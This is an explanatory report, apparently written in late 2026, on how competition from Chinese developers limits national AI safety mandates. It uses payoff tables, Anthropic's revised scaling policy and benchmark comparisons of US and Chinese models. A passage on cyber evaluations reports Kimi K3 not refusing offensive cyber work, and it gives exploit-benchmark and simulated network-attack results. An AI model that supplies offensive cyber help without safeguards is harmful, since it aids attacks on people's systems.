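# Foreign AI developers outside the rules: how far competition from abroad limits national AI mandates

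## Why would a company want its rivals bound by law, and what can leak abroad?

Governments have begun to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. California and New York have passed laws requiring these companies to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the European Union's AI Act has comparable requirements. Stronger measures are under discussion in the United States, including compulsory testing, waiting periods and a government power to block a model. A mandate is a legal duty of this sort that applies to every AI developer of a given kind in a jurisdiction.

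A national mandate reaches roughly as far as the country's border. An American law can bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but leave a developer in China free to carry on as before. If customers, money or technical advantage then move to the Chinese developer, the United States loses part of what it wanted from the law. This loss is competitive leakage. The term "leakage" comes from climate policy, where economists have long worried that a carbon tax in one country would push factories, and their emissions, into another.

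How much leaks abroad depends on why companies find it hard to hold back, and some have been quite open about the reasons.

### Why slowing down alone is hard

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, a column for the news site Axios, reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits of some kind within hours of one another on 30 November 2026. Businesses do not normally ask for such limits, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one.

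Their explanation is competition. A company that has doubts about a finished model may want three more months of testing. It would have to pay for the tests and give up three months of sales, and some customers who signed with a rival in the meantime would not come back. Investors and the most ambitious researchers may also lose confidence in it. Everyone would share the benefit of a somewhat lower chance of disaster, but that benefit would be small if a rival had released something just as risky the week before. Because a company that waits alone bears the whole cost, several companies that would each prefer to go slower all go fast. The markets-bind view generalises from this that competition for customers, capital and staff, more than corporate law, stops AI companies from holding back, so a board may be legally free to wait but feel commercially unable to.

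In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a commercial race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute. Karpf disagrees with Amodei about nearly everything else in this debate and thinks society should stop entrusting him with so much power. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him completely on this point, and called a race for market share and investor cash among unencumbered companies a recipe for the worst outcomes.

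Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave a reason why a company might want its rivals bound by law in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They argued that companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products, because customers pay less for dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators step in. These reasons, they said, are weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a model is, the developers themselves cannot measure it well, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and in 2019 there was hardly any regulation aimed at AI. If there is also a prize for coming first, each company has a motive to move money and time from safety to speed, which pushes the others to do the same. Speed is also valuable to drug companies, but the paper argues that they do not race to the bottom in this way because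 regulation, liability and the market already make them pay for most of their failures.

The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, which Askell and colleagues acknowledged might not exist. Late entrants can free-ride on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business research finds that these advantages often outweigh the benefit of being first. If that holds for AI, companies gain less from speed and the race is less intense.

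### Two companies, with and without a law

Askell and colleagues model the problem as a game in which two companies each choose to cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, or to defect. They use letters for the payoffs, but the table below uses invented numbers because they are easier to follow. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell. A higher payoff is better, and it covers everything the company cares about, including its fear of an accident.

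| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A releases now** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B delays, A gets 8 by releasing and 6 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 3 by releasing and 1 by delaying. Releasing is better for A by 2 either way. B is in the same position, so both release and get 3 each, although neither is reckless or confused. Both would have preferred to delay together and get 6 each.

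Would trust help? Write *p* for the probability that A gives to B's delaying, and call A's four payoffs *a* (both delay), *b* (A delays alone), *c* (A releases alone) and *d* (both release). A should delay when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

With the numbers above, the left side is 1 + 5*p* and the right side is 3 + 5*p*, so no amount of trust in B would justify delay. If releasing alone is worth 5 instead of 8, the right side becomes 3 + 2*p*, and A should delay when it thinks the chance that B will delay is above two thirds. A voluntary pledge can work then, provided companies believe one another.

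A mandate does not need the trust. Suppose the law requires the delay and a company that releases early pays a penalty worth 4.

| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases now** | 4, 1 | −1, −1 |

Delaying is now better by 2 whatever the other company does. Any certain penalty above 2 would be enough. If the regulator catches only half of the violations, a penalty of 4 has an expected value of only 2, and the companies are indifferent. When the law works, neither company pays a penalty and each gets 6 instead of 3. This is why a purely selfish company can want its rivals bound by law and accept being bound itself. People call this a level playing field, meaning that all competitors have the same legal duties, so none loses by complying. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it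 in law."

Askell and colleagues themselves raised several objections to the table. They noted that cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may underinvest in safety without meaning to, and that it is often unclear whether a rival is keeping its word. They also noted that companies interact repeatedly, and that repeated games of this kind are generally easier to solve than a single round, so the table is probably too pessimistic.

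A more basic objection comes from inside Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and that he finds it implausible that the rest of the field would slow down if Anthropic did. Perhaps some companies do not prefer the outcome in which everyone slows down. If so, voluntary cooperation has little to offer them, but a penalty still changes what they do. The objection is therefore much stronger against pledges between companies than against a mandate.

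David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, has another explanation of why the companies ask for rules. VandeHei and Allen report his view that Amodei's plan is regulatory capture, with fixed costs that large developers can absorb and small ones cannot. His suspicion is fair, and the payoff table does not rule it out, because a company could gain from a rule in both ways at once. The two explanations have different implications for who the rule should cover, since a company would want it to cover start-ups if it aimed to shut them out, but not if it only wanted relief from its closest rivals. Anthropic has written that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which fits the desire for relief from rivals, though such a statement is easy to make.

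### A third company, abroad

Now suppose there is also a company C in a country that the law does not reach, so it faces no penalty and releases when it likes. Each time a home company delays, it loses customers and investors to C. If it worries about safety, its loss also includes the harm it expects from a less careful developer setting the pace. Call the total loss *L*, and assume that a home company that releases at once loses nothing to C.

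Breaking the law is now worth 2 + *L* to a home company, up from 2, so the penalty has to be larger than 2 + *L*. If both home companies obey the law, they get 6 − *L* each, compared with 3 each without the law.

| Loss to C from delaying (*L*) | Payoff to A and B if both obey | Penalty needed | Gain over having no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | more than 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | more than 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | more than 6 | −1 |

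The pressure that A and B put on each other is gone in every row. The pressure from C remains, and how much it matters depends on its size. At *L* = 1 the home companies grumble and still want the law. At *L* = 4 the old penalty of 4 no longer keeps them in line, and even with a heavier one they would rather have no mandate, so they can be expected to lobby against it. The line falls at *L* = 3. (The public may want the law well past that line, since the payoffs of two companies leave out most of the people whom an accident would hurt.)

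In the formula, a penalty lowers *c* and *d*, the payoffs of going fast, while a foreign rival lowers *a* and *b*, the payoffs of holding back. A government can always raise the penalty until the home companies obey, but this doesn't restore what they lose to C.

The size of *L* depends mostly on how close behind C is, a disputed empirical question. Askell and colleagues expected the problem to be worse when the front-runners are close together, and a C that is years behind takes very little from anybody. This seems to be why Amodei's proposal for domestic law also includes foreign measures. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says he also wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China. He argues that the lead this preserves would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully.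 In the table's terms, he is asking the government to keep *L* small. He also treats *L* as a limit on how slow the slow path can be. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, from Common Dreams, quotes his view that pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first.

### Anthropic drops a pledge

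People most often cite Anthropic's case in support of the markets-bind view. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, dates from September 2023. Early versions set capability thresholds and listed the safeguards required at each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the thresholds "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures.

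Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. The reasoning follows the payoff table, but with a safety argument in place of a commercial one. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism identifies the speaker as Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer,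 who added that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models. Semafor also noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help.

Under an appendix to the policy, Anthropic would still delay in two cases. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it could.

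A company with the payoffs of the first table would not make the second promise, because when B delays, that company does better by releasing. Anthropic is in effect claiming the other set of payoffs, in which mutual restraint beats winning alone and companies lack only confidence in one another. The appendix also has no exception for foreign companies, so a single Chinese developer near the frontier, without strong safeguards, would be enough to free Anthropic from both promises, even if American law bound every American developer. The law would still apply to Anthropic, but the company's voluntary restraint beyond the law would depend on what happens in China.

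This is weaker evidence that competition constrains developers than the headlines suggested. The company wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, one developer pausing while the rest raced on, had not yet arisen, so it was responding to pressure it expected. The evidence is also the company's own account of its motives. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said it was mainly about design flaws. He thought the old policy would in practice have required protecting the model's parameters against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years, and he saw no plausible way to do that except by pausing, potentially for years, or something equivalent. Anthropic (2026) gave a mixture of reasons in its announcement: the science for deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold was too ambiguous, the political climate was against regulation, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible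 without collective action.

The old pledge was also weaker than it seemed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, points to an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version on, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. On their reading, the company used to start from strong commitments and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker commitments and promises to strengthen them if rivals do the same, or if it is clearly ahead. Not everyone accepts that this is a small difference. One commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote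 that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. That autumn it postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. InfoCom reports that Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause. No law required the delay, so a company can hold back alone, at least for some weeks. This is easier for a company that is ahead, as Karpf thought Anthropic was in September.

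A comparison in InfoCom's report may be more informative than the pledge. Anthropic planned to try waiting 14 days between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on future models, while Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for everybody. Part of the gap may be bargaining, or caution about an untested procedure. But a company that plans a short wait alone and proposes a longer one for everybody is behaving much as the payoff table predicts, and the gap gives a rough idea of how much competition reduces restraint.

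### Measuring what leaks

Climate economists define the leakage rate as the increase in emissions abroad that a policy causes, divided by the reduction at home. If a country cuts 100 units and other countries emit 30 more as a result, the rate is 30% and global emissions fall by 70 units. At 100% the policy leaves global emissions unchanged, and above 100% it raises them.

Carbon leakage can be measured in tonnes, which are the same everywhere, but AI has no equivalent unit. One could count large training runs, releases without proper testing, or months of delay, and each would give a different leakage rate. The formula is still useful because it counts only what the policy causes. Suppose a mandate stops ten untested releases a year at home, and foreign developers make three more than they otherwise would have. Leakage is then 30%. If the foreign developers were going to make twenty untested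 releases anyway, and still make twenty, leakage is zero. Those twenty releases may be very dangerous, and may be an excellent reason for diplomacy, but the mandate did not cause them. Arguments about China often confuse leakage with releases that would have happened anyway.

Both risky development and business can leak abroad, but they need not leak together. Suppose home developers forgo $100 million in sales during a waiting period and foreign developers pick up $30 million of it, while the rest of the customers wait or use last year's model. Business has leaked at a rate of 30%. If the foreign companies served the new customers with a model they had already built, no extra risky development has taken place yet, though it may come later because revenue pays for training.

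Political support for the rule can leak too, and a ratio does not help much here because the damage is to the rule itself. In the first example, the rule cut 100 at home and added 30 abroad, for a net gain of 70. If the 30 alarms legislators and they halve the requirement, the cut at home falls to 50, the increase abroad to 15, and the net gain to 35. Their reaction reduces the net gain by 35, more than the 30 lost to the leak.

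### The routes

Customers can switch only if the foreign model is good enough and they are willing to use it. The kind of mandate also matters. Customers would notice a delayed release immediately, but at first they wouldn't notice the wait Amodei proposes between finishing a model and using it to build the next one. Any loss to foreign rivals would show up one model generation later.

It is harder to predict whether capital and staff would move abroad. If a mandate covers every domestic developer, an investor who dislikes it can't avoid it by moving money from one American developer to another. The money has to go abroad or out of AI altogether, and both are harder than switching between rivals at home. Stricter practices can even attract staff. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's claim that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible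 practice, and that other companies took an interest in the practice once candidates told them so. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. But VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that a good number of staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think the strongest models now in internal use are too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. People with those views are unlikely to leave for a country with looser rules.

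Companies might also relocate to escape regulation. Askell and colleagues wrote that private AI companies "can generally relocate easily", and that national regulation might therefore set off a competition between regulators instead of making development more responsible. They made this claim in passing and gave no example of a developer that had moved. The best-known threat was only to withdraw from a market. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, and within days he said it had no plans to leave. A company that withdraws from a market loses its customers there but keeps its laboratories where they are.

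Frontier developers have so far visibly complied with the laws passed, or say that they do. Anthropic writes that it meets the requirements in California, New York and the European Union by publishing documents, including a compliance framework written for the purpose. This is weak evidence of how developers would respond to stricter rules. Publishing a framework takes little effort, and no company would move abroad to avoid it, but a 90-day wait or a blocked training run could give it a reason to. Moving still looks difficult, because a frontier developer would have to relocate staff and secure access to very large data centres. A company might more plausibly keep its headquarters where it is and shift a training run to a foreign data centre. Whether a mandate covered that run would depend on how legislators drafted it.

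Fear of leakage can lead a government to weaken a mandate, or not pass it at all, before any company moves or customer switches and before anyone knows whether they would. InfoCom reports that President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. Explaining its February change, Anthropic said the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had little traction at the federal level. VandeHei and Allen observed in December that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Not all of this is due to China, since Sacks's objection, for example, concerns American start-ups.

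Competition between governments can also raise the level of regulation, as can international cooperation, according to work cited by Askell and colleagues. Something similar has happened with voluntary standards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first scaling policy, and that the principles behind them later informed the laws in California, New York and Europe. It is much less clear whether a mandate would spread to China in the same way.

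The leakage rate would be negative if activity abroad fell along with activity at home. If a cut of 100 at home led to a cut of 20 abroad, leakage would be −20% and the total cut would be 120. This could happen even if no foreign government copied the mandate, because foreign developers may make progress largely by using what the leaders have shown, sold or published, or by training their models on the leaders' outputs. A slower leader then gives them less to follow. Askell and colleagues wrote that late entrants can free-ride on the front-runner's research, and although they were discussing ordinary commercial competition, the implication for a mandate is the same. The home companies could still lose sales, since a foreign developer could lose much of its source of progress and still win customers during the wait. The same law could therefore shift business abroad while reducing risky development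 there.

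## How close are Chinese developers, and how much business do they take?

How much a home company loses to a foreign rival by holding back (*L* in the payoff table) depends on whether the rival has a model that customers would accept instead. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. The nearest foreign rivals are Chinese. People usually state their lag in months, which sounds more exact than it is. For Kimi K3, the Chinese model that caused the most alarm in 2026, a single analyst's estimates ranged from about one month to eleven, depending on the method.

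### What "six months behind" means

A six-month lead can mean that American developers reached Chinese developers' current level six months ago, or that Chinese developers will need six months to match today's best American model. The two measures are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed.

Suppose the leader scores 100 on a test and has been gaining 2 points a month, and the follower scores 88. The leader scored 88 six months ago, so the follower is six months behind. The follower will need eight months to reach 100 if it gains 1.5 points a month, and four if it gains 3. This catch-up time has to be forecast, while the six-month lag can be calculated from past scores and dates. But a company considering a delay would care more about the catch-up time, because it is roughly how long the leader could stop improving before the follower caught up, assuming the follower does not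 slow down too.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated both for Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. The yardstick was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Kimi K3 came out at about 155.5, between two OpenAI models released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier. For the forward gap, scaling01 took Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April with an estimated score of 161, and drew a trend line through the best Chinese models. The line reaches 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview appeared and nearly eight months after Kimi K3 did. The uncertainty is wide, about nine to fourteen months counted from Mythos Preview.

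These figures count from a model's public release. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that this probably understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds two months for this, which it gives as a personal estimate. For instance, Anthropic's staff had access to a Mythos Preview six weeks before the release, although scaling01 warns that it may not have been the same version as the one released.

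Release dates suit an argument about lost business, because customers can buy only what is on sale. For dangerous capabilities, the relevant date is when a developer first has the model, and by that measure the American lead is probably longer than the published figures suggest. A rule that delayed only releases would shorten only the lead measured by release dates.

### Why the estimates differ

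Two government bodies have done the most careful testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. Britain's AI Security Institute tested only cyber skills, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The figures from the last months of 2026 are looser judgements, such as Dan Wang's in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution).

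| Source | What it compares | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, five domains | about 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026, cyber only | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
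| Freedom Frequency | American and Chinese developers, November 2026 | 6 to 9 |
| ChinaTalk | American and Chinese developers, December 2026 | 6 to 7, before the extra two |

CAISI borrowed its method from the theory of school examinations. It treats models as pupils and benchmark tasks as questions, and assumes that a model of capability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

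It then finds the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit the results. On the scale CAISI reports, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times DeepSeek's. On a task that the DeepSeek model has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The American model that performed most like DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

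DeepSeek had published scores that put V4 Pro level with models only two months old. The choice of tests explains the difference. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5. But it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a software test that CAISI had kept private, and 46% against 79% on a set of abstract puzzles with restricted access. V4 Pro may have trained on material resembling the public tests, or the mathematics tests may now be too easy to separate good models from very good ones. The blogger gleech suggests that Chinese models may generalise less well to unseen tasks. But SPAR (2026), a research project that compared 194 results with independent checks, found that self-reported scores were 5 points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw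 the results, which is a good reason to prefer its figure to DeepSeek's.

The two results for Kimi K3 in the table differ for a similar reason. Artificial Analysis's index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and scaling01 argues that it doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is. It is therefore a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability. Epoch's index estimates how hard each benchmark is, and how sharply it separates models, before scoring models. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind an OpenAI model seven months older.

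Stanford University's AI Index gives a gap of 2.7%, which people often quote beside these figures. This is a difference in score, and converting it to months requires knowing how fast scores rise. A 2.7% gap is nearly three months if the leader gains 1% a month, but about two weeks if it gains 5% a month.

The American lead also depends on the kind of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models released four months earlier on short cyber tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The American lead seems larger on longer tasks, though AISI had fewer of them and treats that evidence as weaker.

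Kimi K3 also trails the leading American models on cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models scored 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3 on none. In the network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

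The evidence on whether the gap is closing is mixed. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Epoch compared models by type of release, not country, but nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, and noted that its provisional score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. He added that "the months are denser now", because progress has sped up and the same number of months covers a larger difference in capability. The judgements from November and December don't show that the gap kept shrinking after July, but they rely on earlier measurements, so they can't rule it out.

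Released Chinese models seem to trail released American ones by roughly six months. The gap is smaller for some kinds of coding and larger for hard mathematics and long autonomous tasks. American companies also have far more computing power, and Chinese developers keep up partly by learning from American models.

### What a Chinese model costs

Customers may accept a model that is six months behind if it is cheap enough. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that Kimi K3 beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding (building web pages and interfaces). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broader ranking of text while costing 40% less. Its developer, Moonshot, promised to publish the model's weights, which would let companies run it on their own machines. Voters in such rankings judge whether they like the result. According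 to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*, they preferred Kimi K3's front-end work about 76% of the time, compared with roughly 58% for its two strongest American rivals.

The saving depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison, and on whether one compares prices per token (the unit of text by which developers charge) or per finished job. Kimi K3 uses a lot of tokens, which raises its cost per job. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* cites Artificial Analysis for Kimi K3's average cost per task. The other figures below come from AISI and CAISI, which compared costs only on tasks that both models had solved.

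| Chinese model | American model | Chinese cost as a share of American |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 | 2% |
| GLM-5.2, $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 | 40% |
| Kimi K3, $0.94 | Claude Opus 4.8, $1.80 | 52% |
| Kimi K3, $0.94 | GPT-5.6 Sol, $1.04 | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | 47% to 141%, depending on the benchmark |

The bottom row is the most useful for a company choosing a supplier. CAISI looked for an American model similar to DeepSeek's in ability and price per token, and found only GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks and more expensive on the other two. An American customer who wants cheap AI of moderate ability can therefore buy it from a domestic developer for close to the Chinese price. The large savings come from replacing a flagship model, which the customer may not have needed.

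### Which customers can switch

In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House technology official, said American companies tell him privately that they are uncomfortable running Chinese open models. They do it anyway because the models cost 5% as much as American ones and the work isn't very complex. He said many of them do not publicise it, so public statements will understate how common the practice is. This evidence is secondhand and gives no market share. Wang's claim that American developers can make far more revenue than Chinese ones is also unquantified. A reliable count would be more useful than another benchmark.

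The business Chinese developers take would be hard to measure in any case, because people can use a model with public weights without paying its developer. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on rented Nvidia chips, and a company can do the same without paying DeepSeek. An American developer loses all the revenue from a customer who switches this way, but the Chinese developer may gain only reputation. ChinaTalk similarly argues that revenue American companies lost in a slowdown would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. This weakens the worry that a mandate would fund the next generation of Chinese models.

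The customers best able to switch have simple, high-volume work and engineers who can run a model themselves. Running it themselves answers one common objection, because no data goes back to the developer, but it does not remove the fear of hidden flaws. Edelman finds European governments nervous about both Chinese models, which they cannot fully vet, and American ones, which Washington could cut off. Customers who need the best available model for mathematics, science or long autonomous tasks have little reason to switch. Mowshowitz expected Kimi K3 to be too slow and expensive to replace the small open models and usually worse than the top closed ones, but to do some work in between very well.

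Most of this business is not leakage, since a company that runs DeepSeek's model to save money would do so with or without a mandate. A waiting period need not send many more customers abroad, because the previous American model stays on sale and, given the American lead of about six months, will usually still be better than any Chinese model. Front-end coding in July 2026 was an exception, and there will be others.

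Developers could lose customers for longer under a rule requiring safeguards. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with offensive cyber work, while the American scores above come from versions with their safeguards switched off. A security company whose legitimate work is blocked by the public American versions may prefer a weaker model that doesn't refuse. Waiting would not bring that customer back, because the safeguards are permanent.

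Restraint at home may also help foreign sellers by making their models look closer to the leading ones. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 looked so close partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models, given legal uncertainty about releasing systems with dangerous skills. If this guess is right, restraint caused some of the shock of July 2026, and a law that delayed releases would produce more such shocks.

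### Rivals at home and rivals in China

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he explained that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Releases in 2026 support his point about the gap between American developers. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models ahead of Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, came out 30 days apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI released new versions of its own models the same month.

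Suppose a company leads its nearest American rival by two months and the best Chinese developer by six. If it waits three months before its next release while the others carry on, it falls a month behind the American rival but stays three months ahead of the Chinese developer. If a law makes both American companies wait three months, their order does not change, and the leader stays at least three months ahead of the Chinese developer. A delay of six months or more would erase the leader's advantage over the Chinese developer.

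In *AI #197*, from early December, Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but said he was still mostly using the older Claude Opus 5.5, because Astra had become less useful in many ways. One user's preference is weak evidence, but it suggests that a few weeks' delay may hurt a company less than Amodei's "very substantial" implies.

Competition for staff is even more domestic than competition for customers. Zilan Qian of GovAI reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. She also reports that leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and that their researchers have less computing power for experiments. An engineer who finds Anthropic too slow will go to OpenAI or Google, which a national mandate also covers.

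The effect on investment is a stronger reason to take Chinese competition seriously. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena rankings, said that Kimi K3 could make investors rethink their assumptions if businesses choose free, customisable models over expensive proprietary ones. Axios saw pressure on the prices American developers can charge, and so on the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Chinese developers can do this damage without reaching the frontier, by making slightly older capabilities nearly free. The pressure would exist without any mandate, but a company with thinner margins is less able to afford a mandated delay.

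Chinese competition also affects some American companies more than others. In July, scaling01 found Google behind the Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index, and The Decoder reported that Google's next flagship model was months late because it had missed performance targets. A company in that position may lose customers to a Chinese model before it loses them to the American leader, and would have more to fear from a national rule that didn't cover foreign developers. By mid-November, Google said it ranked first on Artificial Analysis' ranking of coding agents, so which company is most exposed may change within months.

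Most of the time, most American developers face more pressure from domestic competitors than from Chinese ones, and a national mandate can remove that domestic pressure. Competition from China may influence legislators more than developers. Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently put China months behind, yet people in Washington still talk as though it were about to win. When she asked there how large a lead would allow a slower pace, nobody had a clear answer. After Kimi K3 appeared, David Sacks argued that America could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation.

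## Are developers in China really unbound?

No real Chinese developer is quite as free as company C in the payoff tables, which faced no penalty and released when it liked. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must filter its training data, test the model's answers and file the service with the authorities.

Any rule that slows a Chinese developer or raises its costs makes it a weaker competitor, even if the rule has nothing to do with safety. A political-content test that delayed a Chinese model by three months would protect OpenAI's sales as much as a bioweapons test that caused the same delay. But only rules about dangerous capabilities reduce the harm that a less careful rival might do, so Chinese law could weaken competition from Chinese developers without reducing that harm.

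### The rules in force

China still had no general AI law in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), although its cabinet announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) noted. Developers instead face narrower rules, most of them from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

| Rule | Stage | What a developer must do | Authority |
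|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Before public release | Carry out a security assessment, then file or register the service | CAC and its provincial offices |
| Technical document TC260-003 (2024) and the national standard based on it (November 2025) | Training, release and use | Filter data, test answers and refusals, monitor users | No separate enforcer; it supports the filing process |
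| Labelling standard, September 2025 | Use | Put visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content | CAC with other agencies |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | No particular stage | Little specific to AI; the new AI article mostly commits the state to support research and monitor risks | CAC with other agencies |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Development and use | Be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents | CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry |
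| Rules on human-like AI services, July 2026 | Use | Protect users, especially children, from harmful interactions | CAC with other agencies |
| Export registration, October 2026 | Transfer abroad | Register listed AI technology before exporting it | Ministry of Commerce |

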